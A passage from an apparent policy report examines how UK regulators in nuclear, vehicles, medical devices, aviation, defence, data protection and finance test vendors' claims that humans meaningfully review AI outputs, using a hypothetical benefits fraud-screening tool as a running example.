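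| How long the operator has to detect a failure and recover | How long does a caseworker have before the money stops? |
| That the design protects against foreseeable failures or limits the harm | What catches a wrong flag that the caseworker misses? |
| That the alternative method works if the tool fails completely | Can the office still screen claims without the tool? |

GNS conceded that the tool played a safety role and moved it from "unclassified" to Class 3, the same class as the control system it runs on. It also supplied videos of crews using the tool in a control room simulator. ONR concluded from these that the crew had enough other instruments to check a diagnosis, so they could in principle detect a failure, but this did not establish how often they would. The videos also showed that crews were reluctant to turn the tool off when they knew it was faulty, because its screen brought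 together information they found useful. ONR required whoever eventually builds the plant to produce more evidence about the tool.

In this case, ONR audited a vendor's claim about human oversight at the design level. It rejected the claim, obtained evidence about the product and its users, and published the result. The same problem would arise with an AI tool.

The audit also had limits. The inspector worked from a sample of the vendor's documents, analysis by ONR's contractors, and recordings. On several topics, the inspector found "a claim being evidenced by another claim". For example, the vendor supported its claim that the lighting was adequate by stating that the lighting was suitable. The vendor had not yet designed the control room screens in detail, and it left 155 of 278 recommended improvements to the plant's future operator. ONR still recommended accepting the design from a human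 factors perspective, with 15 findings for that operator to resolve.

A vendor can also choose what to submit. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors* (2025) covers the BWRX-300, a small reactor whose vendor claims it can stay safe for 72 hours after a fault without operator action. The inspector had planned to check a selection of claims about operators. The vendor had analysed the operators' tasks but submitted no detailed support for individual claims. ONR accepted that this was the vendor's decision and assessed the operator's role more generally. The vendor ended the process at Step 2 and did not seek formal acceptance of the design. ONR would need the missing evidence before it allowed anyone to build the reactor.

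### Automated vehicles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving in Great Britain only if it passes a "self-driving test" and meets any further requirements in regulations, as the law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. A car whose driver must watch for the system's mistakes fails, even if the manufacturer says drivers will be attentive.

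The Act defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is on. The vehicle can issue a "transition demand", which tells this person to take control within a set period. Under section 7 of the Act, the user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to respond, and the vehicle must deal safely with a user who does not respond.

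The official who decides on authorisation would therefore have to examine a specific claim about human behaviour, for example that someone who has been reading for an hour can understand the traffic and start driving within the ten seconds a manufacturer gives them to take over. Simulator trials could measure this. The rule about users who do not respond would also be useful for the fraud tool. A ten-day timer confirms unopened flags as if the caseworker had agreed with them, whereas under a design based on the vehicle rule, the claimant's payments would continue until someone made a decision.

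While the self-driving feature is on, the user has immunity from many driving offences. According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead. The user loses this immunity if they have not taken over by the end of the transition period. The company cannot hand over responsibility just by describing the user as in charge.

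Sections 24 and 25 of the Act make it an offence for companies in the scheme to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them safety information that is false or misleading. The penalty is heavier if the offence is connected with a death or serious injury. A manufacturer that left bad takeover trial results out of its application could be committing a crime. The fraud tool's vendor has no comparable duty to report bad test results to a regulator.

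Most of this is not yet in force, so nobody can get a vehicle authorised under the Act. On 15 May 2026 ministers brought in most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services, such as self-driving taxis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* is still producing the detailed regulations and vehicle approval procedures. The government aims to have the full system running in late 2027.

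Limits on marketing will arrive sooner. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains that from 7 January 2027, companies will not be able to market driver assistance as if it were self-driving. These limits apply directly to what a vendor says about the human role, but they target suggestions that a driver can stop paying attention. The fraud tool's brochure exaggerates in the other direction, by suggesting that a caseworker is paying attention.

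### Medical devices

Bird & Bird explain that software with a medical purpose, including AI, normally counts as a medical device and must meet the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 before it goes on the market. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the regulations but does not assess most devices itself. It designates "approved bodies", many of them private companies, which manufacturers pay to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so a body in another country may have done the assessment.

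An approved body checks the manufacturer's technical file and quality system, and both can contain evidence about the people who will use the device. The regulations require manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error as far as possible and to consider users' training and knowledge. For an AI tool that reads mammograms, the file might include usability tests with radiologists, warnings about the tool's limits, and clinical studies. An assessor could ask whether radiologists understood the score on the screen and could easily reject it.

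The regulations set no minimum share of the tool's errors that radiologists must catch, so a sufficiently accurate tool could pass even if its users seldom notice when it is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced readers. Approved bodies do not normally publish their assessments, so a hospital usually can't see how thoroughly the assessor tested the human role.

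An oversight claim can also mean that no approved body reviews a product. Manufacturers of most Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, declare their own compliance. Diagnostic software belongs in a higher class if the manufacturer intends it to allow "direct diagnosis". A manufacturer may be able to argue for Class I on the grounds that its software only informs a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. GNS used similar reasoning about the safety engineer, but ONR had inspectors in place to challenge it before approval. The MHRA is considering moving some of this software into higher classes, but Bird & Bird reported in early 2026 that the regulator had not yet made any binding changes for AI.

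The pressure for reform is strong. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which received 761 responses to a call for evidence. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, though people who chose to respond may be more critical than the health sector as a whole. According to *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the main criticism is that the rules were written for devices that do not change.

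In September 2026 the commission recommended introducing new AI tools in stages and monitoring them continuously. It also wanted stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and easy public access to device information, including incidents, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Continuous monitoring could reveal whether clinicians catch fewer errors as they get used to a tool, which a study before approval cannot show. The commission only advises, so the government and the MHRA would have to turn its recommendations into rules.

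### Aviation

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) approves aircraft designs before the aircraft can enter service, although for foreign aircraft it can rely partly on another country's assessment. For large aeroplanes, the design standards require cockpit equipment to let a trained crew do its tasks safely and to help the crew manage its errors. A manufacturer can show that it meets these standards through analysis and through trials with pilots in simulators or in flight. The approval therefore already covers claims about what pilots will notice and do.

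The CAA has produced less on AI so far. It has published a strategy for regulating AI and advanced automation, which it calls its response to "emerging AI-enabled automation" (CAA, 2024). It plans to issue its first regulatory guidance on AI in early 2027, for each of its functions as appropriate. Its examples of AI include software that predicts maintenance problems from aircraft sensors "while maintaining human oversight", but the example does not cover how anyone would test that oversight.

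### Defence

If a company sells the armed forces software that suggests targets, and promises that a human operator makes a real decision about each one, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets the rules itself. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), MOD's policy on dependable AI, says that MOD needs assurance that commercial vendors' technologies are safe and reliable. Suppliers have to demonstrate their competence and provide assurance for their products, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon.

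The MOD also checks compliance. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major MOD organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. According to the May 2024 minutes of the MOD's AI ethics panel, this governance is meant to assure ministers "and, ultimately, Parliament" (MOD, 2024). The Defence Safety Authority, whose aviation branch approves the design of military aircraft, is separate from the commands it regulates but is also part of the MOD.

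No outside regulator is responsible for checking whether such a supplier's claim about human control is true. Health and safety law and data protection law apply to parts of the MOD's work, with exemptions for defence and national security, but neither sets a standard for an operator's decision about a target. Parliamentary committees can question ministers and suppliers, and the National Audit Office can examine how the MOD manages a programme, but they do not approve the software before use.

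In some respects the MOD is better placed to audit a vendor than any civilian regulator. It can require access to code in the contract, it employs people who know the operational task, and it can refuse to buy. But it is not independent of the project. It wants the capability, may be under pressure to field it quickly, and can keep an unfavourable result secret. Some secrecy is unavoidable with weapons, but an outside inspector with security clearance could work under the same restrictions.

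### Carrying design review over to AI software

ONR's strongest advantage over METR's researchers at OpenAI was that GNS needed its permission. GNS could have refused to justify its diagnostic tool, but it would have risked not getting the reactor accepted. A company that can sell its software without anyone's approval loses little by giving an auditor only the records it has selected, or none. The trade body NIA adds, in *ONR asked by government to start TerraPower reactor assessment*, that regulators have the most influence over a design when they get involved early. By the time a benefits office finds a timer in its fraud tool, a hundred other customers may already depend on the tool.

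Approval also puts the burden of proof on the designer. GNS had to justify relying on the safety engineer to catch the tool's mistakes. When it failed to do so, ONR could object without proving that the engineer would miss them. The ICO, by contrast, must establish that a benefits office has broken the law before penalising it, so it has to find the evidence of poor oversight itself.

The regulators' charges pay for people who can judge the answers. The Environment Agency recovers its costs from the reactor vendor under a formal agreement, and ONR also charges for its work. These charges are affordable for a reactor that costs billions of pounds, but a small company selling a £50,000 screening tool would find them much harder to afford. Medical device reviews are cheaper, but this is because the regulations let manufacturers choose and pay a private assessor and exempt many low-risk products.

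Speed is another difficulty. ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000 took more than four years, but a software vendor may change its product every few weeks. A small change to the caseworker's screen could invalidate the evidence that caseworkers catch errors. The MHRA is working on guidance for one possible solution, in which a manufacturer gets a plan for future changes approved in advance. Under such a plan, an approver could allow routine corrections but require new user tests whenever the vendor changed the screen, the thresholds or the timer.

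A more basic problem with general-purpose software is that design review depends on knowing what the operator is supposed to do. A reactor has a trained crew, a known list of faults and a calculated time for each response. A general-purpose language model might summarise benefit files in one office and draft legal letters in another, with different reviewers and different errors. Its developer could show that the model stops when told to, but not that every customer's staff will notice its mistakes.

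A finished product with one defined use, such as the fraud tool, is much closer to a medical device. An assessor could name the user, list the likely errors and test whether caseworkers catch them, even if the product runs on someone else's general-purpose model. Someone would still need to check the deployer's caseloads, as a reactor's operator needs its own licence after ONR accepts the design. UK law requires no such approval for the fraud tool, although some proposals for regulating high-risk AI would introduce it.

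## What UK regulators' audits have examined

An official check of the fraud tool would normally be an audit, carried out after a benefits office had started using the tool. The ICO has audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools, which is similar to auditing the fraud tool's vendor. It has also audited police forces that use facial recognition, whose officers are supposed to check a match before acting on it.

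### How the ICO audits AI systems

The ICO describes its method in a guide for organisations it may audit. Its audits are free and cover both companies that design AI systems and organisations that buy them or rent them as a service. The ICO can compel an audit, but it mostly works by consent. It calls auditing "a positive and educative process" and expects to use its enforcement powers rarely.

Before the audit, the ICO agrees the scope with the organisation. Human review is one of 13 areas listed in the guide, so an audit may leave it out. Auditors then ask for documents, which can include policies, technical specifications and product design documents. The audit lasts three to five days, some of it by video call. Auditors interview staff, watch work on shared screens, look at examples of how the system handles personal data and, "where appropriate", test the organisation's safeguards.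 The organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors. At the end of each day, the auditors tell the organisation about any concerns, which gives it a chance to find more evidence.

An audit like this could well uncover the fraud tool's ten-day timer, since an auditor might read about it in a design document or see it when an engineer shares the settings page. But if the documents omit the timer and nobody on the schedule mentions it, the auditor has little reason to look for it. The ICO accepts that a visit of three to five days cannot be conclusive for a system that processes a substantial volume of personal data.

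In its final report, the ICO rates each area and makes recommendations, which the organisation can accept, partially accept or reject. The ICO publishes an executive summary but not the detailed findings.

### The toolkit page on human review

For each control, the ICO auditors' toolkit gives the objective, the risk of not having it and the evidence to look for. It often sets separate objectives for the "builder" and the "buyer" of a system. Much of the suggested evidence is paperwork, such as job descriptions, meeting minutes and policies. The part on software changes would be more useful for detecting a hidden timer. It calls for a record of every new version, including when the builder released it and to whom, and for builders to consult buyers before a release. If the vendor added the timer in an update, an accurate record should show it.

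The ICO's toolkit page *Human review* describes a control under which reviewers have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI's decisions. The risk it describes is that, without structured testing, reviews don't happen or don't work. It attributes reviews that aren't meaningful to automation bias and a lack of interpretability. A second control covers mistakes that reviewers introduce, and under it organisations should be able to overturn the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer".

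The table compares the page with the five parts of the fraud tool's claim.

| Part of the claim | What the page asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No route to action bypasses the caseworker | Regular assessments of where human review is most appropriate | Whether the software has a route around the review |
| The screen shows what the caseworker needs in order to disagree | Training, guidelines and checklists for reviewers | Whether the facts needed to reject a flag are on the screen |
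| The caseworker has time and authority | A manageable caseload, enough resources, and reviewers who can influence senior decisions | How many cases a day are manageable |
| A rejection takes effect | A log of overrides, with reasons | Whether the payment system acts on the override |
| Caseworkers do catch errors | A test plan with a sample size, target accuracy and tolerance | What share of wrong outputs reviewers must catch |

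The page covers time and authority well, and auditors can investigate both through interviews and staffing records. It is weakest on catching errors. The organisation sets its own targets for the AI system's errors, so an office could meet them without knowing how many of those errors its caseworkers miss.

The page comes close to recommending a planted-error test. Its "options to consider" include "mystery shopping exercises", in which someone deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The wording is unclear, because the misleading information is meant to appear "if the human disagrees with the AI", whereas a test of automation bias would check whether the reviewer disagrees when the AI is wrong. The exercise is only an option, so an organisation can meet the ICO's expectations without trying it.

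### Companies that sell AI recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited several companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates (ICO, 2024). All of them consented to the audits, which covered ten areas, including whether people meaningfully checked the AI and its outputs.

According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors reviewed policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and read design documents and system specifications. An audit of employers alone would probably have missed this evidence about the products' design. But the methods the ICO lists do not include running the tools, testing them with invented candidates or watching recruiters use them.

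Most of the companies had a person involved at some point, for example to review a sample of the AI's outputs. Where this was a formal stage, reviewers were trained on what to check and how to record problems, but informal reviewers typically had no training and didn't review outputs consistently or thoroughly. The ICO told the companies with informal reviews to document the process and train the reviewers.

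Most of these findings concern quality checks by the vendor's own staff. These checks are a kind of systemic oversight, which differs from the promise that a recruiter will consider each applicant. A vendor could carefully check 1% of its scores while its customers reject everyone below a certain score without opening their applications.

The ICO reported that the tools were "designed and intended only to support human recruiters". Most gave a grade or a "fit" score, or suggested traits and skills, for recruiters to consider. The ICO gave no figures for how often recruiters disagreed with a score or how long they spent on an application. It suggested that vendors prevent recruiters from progressing or rejecting candidates based solely on a score, which is advice about the product's design. It also suggested recording the intended use in contracts, marketing and training materials, which would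 be much easier but would not prevent recruiters from relying solely on a score.

One company sold a search tool that suggested candidates from a large database. The company didn't check the suggestions and relied on recruiters to report bad ones, but it had never made this clear to the recruiters or given them a way to report. It could still have claimed in a brochure that experienced recruiters monitored the tool's results. The auditors found the problem by asking ordinary questions and requesting evidence, without reading any code, so even a light audit can disprove some oversight claims.

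Other vendors did better. Some reviewed a random sample of grades and studied the grades recruiters had changed, to look for patterns in the AI's scoring.

The audits also include an example of Green's concern that an untested oversight claim can lower the standard for the AI itself. One company had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". The ICO said this would usually break the law if the AI made decisions without human intervention. It seems to have been more lenient here because the tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, recruiting managers had training, and recruiters changed inaccurate grades. But the changed grades don't show how many inaccurate ones the recruiters left unchanged.

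*AI in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that human oversight in these tools was often "a control of form rather than substance". The search tool is a clear example. The ICO's findings are more mixed, and the ICO didn't measure how well the better-organised reviews worked.

The ICO made 296 recommendations across all ten areas. The companies accepted 97% of them and partially accepted the rest. The ICO later went back to companies with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had started work on the changes. Companies that gave feedback scored the audits between 9.0 and 9.7 out of 10 for helping them understand and reduce privacy risks. Those are good results for a cooperative approach, but companies might respond less favourably to an auditor looking for false claims.

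The ICO probably did not legally need the vendors' consent to audit them, because it can compel audits of both controllers and processors. Most of the vendors had trained one central model on information from all their customers, which the ICO says makes a vendor a controller for that work. Some vendors had wrongly described themselves as processors.

### Employers who thought a person was deciding

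In March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, its second report on recruitment, this time about employers. The report draws on evidence that more than 30 employers provided between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO describes this as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". The ICO reviewed privacy information and risk assessments as well as what employers said about their processes.

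Many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that some may have wrongly classed their tools as decision support when the tools could have been making the decisions. These employers therefore lacked the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

The problem was most noticeable when employers rejected people. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Spending five minutes on each candidate would take more than 800 hours, and employers buy these tools to save that time. A recruiter is therefore much more likely to look closely at the candidates who do well than at those the tool has ruled out.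 Even if a recruiter reviewed all 100 people hired, the vendor's statement that "a recruiter makes the final decision" could be false for nearly everyone else.

Employers also automatically filtered out applicants using yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO says these don't count as decisions, because the software applies a fixed rule without analysing the candidate. An audit of data protection compliance could therefore pass a product that rejects people without human review, even if the vendor had promised that a person reads every application.

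The 2024 audits examined vendors and found tools meant to support human decisions, while the 2026 report examined employers and found that many tools were probably making the decisions. The employers weren't necessarily using the audited vendors' tools, and the 2026 report doesn't name any tools or employers or cover outcomes for candidates. Neither followed one product from the vendor's design to an employer's hiring decisions, which is how an auditor would find out whether the vendor's claim held for a particular customer.

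The ICO has also been talking to the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of Great Britain's benefits system. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) says this work concerned safeguards for automated decisions and that the ICO would publish its conclusions later in the year. This work is the ICO's closest to the benefits example, but the update describes it as engagement rather than an audit.

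### Police facial recognition

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems compare faces on camera with a watchlist, while retrospective systems compare a stored image with a database. The ICO first audited police use of this technology at South Wales Police and Gwent Police. South Wales Police had lost the *Bridges* case five years before the audit because it had not checked its software for bias.

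The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) is an 11-page summary of an audit that both forces agreed to. Auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They also observed a pilot in which officers used a mobile device to identify people. The ICO gave its top rating, "high" assurance, to both live and retrospective use of the technology. It mainly asked for improvements to retention periods and document reviews.

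In a blog post published with the summary, the ICO (2025) said that the forces had ensured "human oversight from trained staff" and that no decisions were solely automated. The summary presents no evidence on human review, such as the number of alerts that officers rejected or how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The London officers' mistakes show why such figures matter.

The audit's scope included whether the design of each system "meets expectations of fairness and accuracy", but the ICO says that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information, "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". The demonstrations would have given auditors useful evidence about the design by showing what an officer sees when the system raises an alert, but not how the officer behaves at the end of a long shift.

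The full report might answer some of these questions, but the ICO has not released it. The ICO's public record of a request for a copy, *IC-418086-K1W9* (2025), gives the outcome as "Information withheld".

A regulator that depends on cooperation may not know which questions to ask. Three months after the summary came out, a deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had only just learned of historical bias in the algorithm that forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. She was disappointed that nobody had told the ICO earlier, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies".

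Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition before the audit because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that academics had found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups.

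The Essex system went through a practical test, but the ICO didn't run it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes how the force used paid actors to measure how often the cameras recognised people on a watchlist. At the setting in use, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those people, and wrong identifications were extremely rare. The test measured the software's accuracy, which an auditor would need to know before judging the officers, but it couldn't show whether officers notice a wrong alert. Wrong alerts were so rare that an ordinary deployment would provide few chances to find out. The force later revised its procedures and said it was ready to resume using the system.

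The ICO audited only retrospective facial recognition in Leicestershire, because the force wasn't using live facial recognition at the time. The ICO's *Leicestershire Police* (2026) records that this audit was also by consent. West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester were next on the ICO's timetable. In 2025 the ICO had said it would also audit the Metropolitan Police, but its March 2026 update did not mention that force.

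The results became less favourable as the programme went on. In August 2026 the ICO published a report on five forces, with 107 recommendations. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes the report's conclusion that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". Forces needed to provide clearer senior oversight and better training, make sure that staff understood their roles, and check that their systems were accurate. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that compliance was higher for live than for retrospective use. The forces accepted or partially accepted every recommendation.

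The strongest evidence on what officers do with matches came from the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's November 2026 report on retrospective facial recognition. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, which required further enquiries before they took enforcement action. Others didn't do enough to corroborate a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action.

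The inspectors' findings concern what happened after the software produced a match, so they bear directly on whether human review works. A force's policy may say that every match is intelligence and not evidence, but that is no protection if the investigator has never heard of the distinction, and the policy document may not reveal this problem. The inspectorate reported no rate of missed errors, and it inspected police forces, not the companies that supply their software. Eight days before the Guardian's article, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would create an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

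### Evidence from other regulators

It is harder to tell whether Ofcom or the financial regulators have ever examined a claim of human review. The FCA and the PRA do not normally publish skilled person reports, so one on how bank staff handle an AI tool's flags could exist without the public knowing.

Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the EHRC joined a court case about the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition cameras. Litigation can force the police to justify their safeguards in public, but a court normally decides on the evidence the parties bring. It does not run test faces through the system to count how many wrong alerts officers accept.

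### Design, publication and consent

The ICO came closest to examining oversight at the design level when it read recruitment vendors' design documents and watched the South Wales and Gwent demonstrations, which gave it evidence about the products as well as the policies around them. But the published accounts do not describe auditors searching the code for ways around the reviewer, planting errors for the reviewer to catch, or asking specialists to decide a sample of cases again. The ICO can therefore say whether an organisation has arranged for a person to review the AI's outputs, but it has not published evidence of how many errors that person catches.

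The audits found a vendor with no way for recruiters to report mistakes, reviewers without training, and companies that had misunderstood their legal responsibilities. Any of these findings is a good reason to doubt an oversight claim. The audits are much weaker grounds for believing one, and the ICO warns in its South Wales and Gwent summary that the ratings may not represent "a comprehensive assessment of compliance".

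Buyers get little help from what the ICO publishes. The recruitment report calls the companies in its case studies "Organisation A", so an employer cannot tell whether its own supplier sold the unchecked search tool. The ICO also published questions for employers to ask vendors, but an employer would still be relying on the vendor's answers. The police summaries name the forces but leave out the detailed findings. Anonymity may have encouraged vendors to take part and speak frankly, and publishing some details could expose security weaknesses. Neither reason would prevent the ICO from publishing a named vendor's claim about human oversight with a short statement of how the auditors checked it.

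The need for consent also affects which vendors are audited. Vendors proud of their safeguards may volunteer, but a vendor has reason to decline if it knows its product bypasses the human reviewer. The auditors still made 296 recommendations to the recruitment vendors that agreed, so there is little reason to assume that the rest of the industry is doing well. A vendor that agrees also has advance notice and helps set the scope, so it could offer the auditors the customer whose configuration works best.

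The ICO could use an assessment notice to compel a company that refuses an audit, and to widen the audit's scope. But a company that fears a penalty may answer every question through its lawyers, and an appeal could delay the audit for months. A notice also wouldn't change what the auditors do. If they spent the week on the same interviews and documents, they still wouldn't know how many wrong flags the benefits office's caseworkers had missed.

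## Staff, budgets and dependence on voluntary access

A regulator needs staff as well as legal powers to find out how many wrong flags caseworkers miss. If specialists spent 20 minutes on each of 500 flags that caseworkers had accepted, the review would take about 167 hours, or four and a half weeks of one person's time. Reading the vendor's code and planting errors would take longer still. Most of the public evidence on whether UK bodies could staff this work comes from the bodies themselves, which have budgets to argue for and reputations to protect.

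### Three regulators at a parliamentary hearing

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned officials from Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC about AI. One member asked whether they needed more money, expertise, powers or guidance.

Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, answered that AI products change very fast but that Ofcom had the resources to meet the challenge, with around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He didn't say whether the 60 were among the 100, or how Ofcom divided them between online safety and its other work, such as broadcasting and post. Ofcom estimates that its online safety rules cover about 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each AI expert.

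A full audit of one AI moderation tool, with planted errors and a code review, might take five people six weeks. Six Ofcom experts working on nothing else could complete about nine such audits a year. Neither of the other two witnesses described a team that could do as much. But some of the five auditors would need to be experienced moderators or people who run experiments on human judgement, and a count of AI experts doesn't include them.

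The EHRC can demand evidence from almost anyone during a formal inquiry, but it has little money for inquiries. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that its budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, the minimum it then needed for its statutory functions, and had not changed since, although she expected a small increase for the coming year. She called this a 35% cut over ten years, which would mean that the EHRC needs about £26 million to buy what £17.1 million used to buy. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

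Stephenson said social security was less regulated than healthcare and was one of the areas where the EHRC could do more with more funding. Her example, which was very close to the fraud tool, was the use of AI by HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, to look for people who still claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some might have returned over the land border from the Republic of Ireland to Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. A caseworker who saw only a record of a departure would have had little reason to reject the flag.

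William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, gave no figures for its technical staff or caseload. He said the ICO "can always use more to do more" but works within the budget it has. Its remit covers personal data across the economy, so it has to choose a small number of targets. The new power to order reports from outside experts should help, because the organisation under investigation pays for them. The ICO would still need staff who can specify a planted-error test and recognise a bad one. The choice of planted errors can change the result from 36% to 77%, and an official who didn't know this might accept whichever figure the expert supplied.

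### Human oversight in the evidence to the committee

No witness at the hearing described testing whether human reviewers catch an AI system's errors. Malcolm spoke about safeguards for automated decisions and the code of practice that the ICO has to write. Breeze supported a right of appeal for people affected by such decisions. One member said it was unclear whether regulators' sandboxes, in which companies develop products with a regulator's advice, test AI for possible harm to human rights. Malcolm replied that the ICO's sandbox gives companies useful feedback and discussed how to make sandboxes faster and run them jointly, but he didn't describe any test.

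Stephenson made an oversight claim of her own. The EHRC had used AI to sort more than 50,000 responses to a public consultation; an earlier draft had drawn about 500. She told the committee that the software only grouped the responses into themes, which people then reviewed. Without it, she said, the work would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody on the committee asked how many responses the reviewers had moved to a different theme, though they may well have been careful. A regulator with a frozen budget has the same reason as a benefits office to buy software that saves staff time and to limit the time spent checking it.

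Stephenson also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He struggled to find any way to resolve the problem except a court case, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. A regulator can expose a missing human safeguard by helping one person to sue, but this is a slow and expensive way to learn about a product.

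### Whether the ICO's existing powers suffice

A committee member asked whether the regulators' powers were enough to prevent AI from harming human rights and equality. Malcolm said the ICO had sufficient powers to intervene when something goes wrong, including powers to get the information it needs. That is a fair description for personal data, because the ICO can inspect the benefits office, watch its caseworkers at work and order an expert report.

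Malcolm's answer leaves out software-only vendors, which the ICO cannot audit with an assessment notice. He told the committee that the ICO's remit is about protecting data, and accepted that there are "open questions" about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many companies build products. Officials who appear before Parliament also have an interest in presenting their regulator as able to do its job, and those who want a larger budget have an interest in stressing what it cannot afford.

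Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse approval for a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that the ICO has "no veto as such". The duty to consult falls on the organisation that controls the data, so a vendor can already be selling the fraud tool when the first benefits office consults the ICO.

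Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 UK regulators with a remit for AI and concludes from the hearing that the constraint was capacity rather than a lack of statutory powers. This fits the EHRC's evidence on discrimination better than it fits Ofcom's, because Ofcom lacks powers that more staff would not provide. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom regulates companies' use of AI but has no powers over the "upstream layer", the developers of the underlying models.

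### What banks know about the AI they buy

The best figures on deployers' knowledge of their vendors' products come from finance. The Bank of England and FCA surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms described. Among the "high-materiality" systems, which firms rated as most important, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

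Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they had built themselves. To manage the bought-in systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Some firms probably had deep knowledge and also relied on assurances, since 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%. Most of the others appear to rely heavily on what vendors tell them.

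These figures are percentages of firms, and ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so a regulator can't use them to work out how many systems are poorly understood by their users. Firms also rated their own knowledge, and a bank has little incentive to tell its supervisors that it doesn't understand an important system. Participation was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* points out, so firms with weak controls may have stayed away. Both effects would make the published figures too favourable.

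Suppose the FCA asks a bank whether a member of staff reviews every fraud flag before the software freezes an account. If the bank bought the software, the person who answers may look in the contract, find the vendor's promise that someone does, and reply yes. The FCA then has only the vendor's claim, repeated by the bank. If it asked twenty banks that use the same software, it could get twenty matching answers that all rely on that claim.

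The FCA would do better to ask for things the bank can observe, such as the time between each flag and each freeze, or the name of the account that confirmed the freeze. If the bank could not produce these records, that would also be useful to know. The FCA still could not examine the vendor's code unless the contract gave access or the FCA ordered a skilled person report, which would oblige the vendor to help.

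DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) also reports that 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Yet many firms depend on people to supervise AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice. Among the same respondents, 80% used agents to support human decisions and 22% used agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% gave agents broad autonomy, but that low figure is reassuring only if the people who approve agents' actions notice the bad ones.

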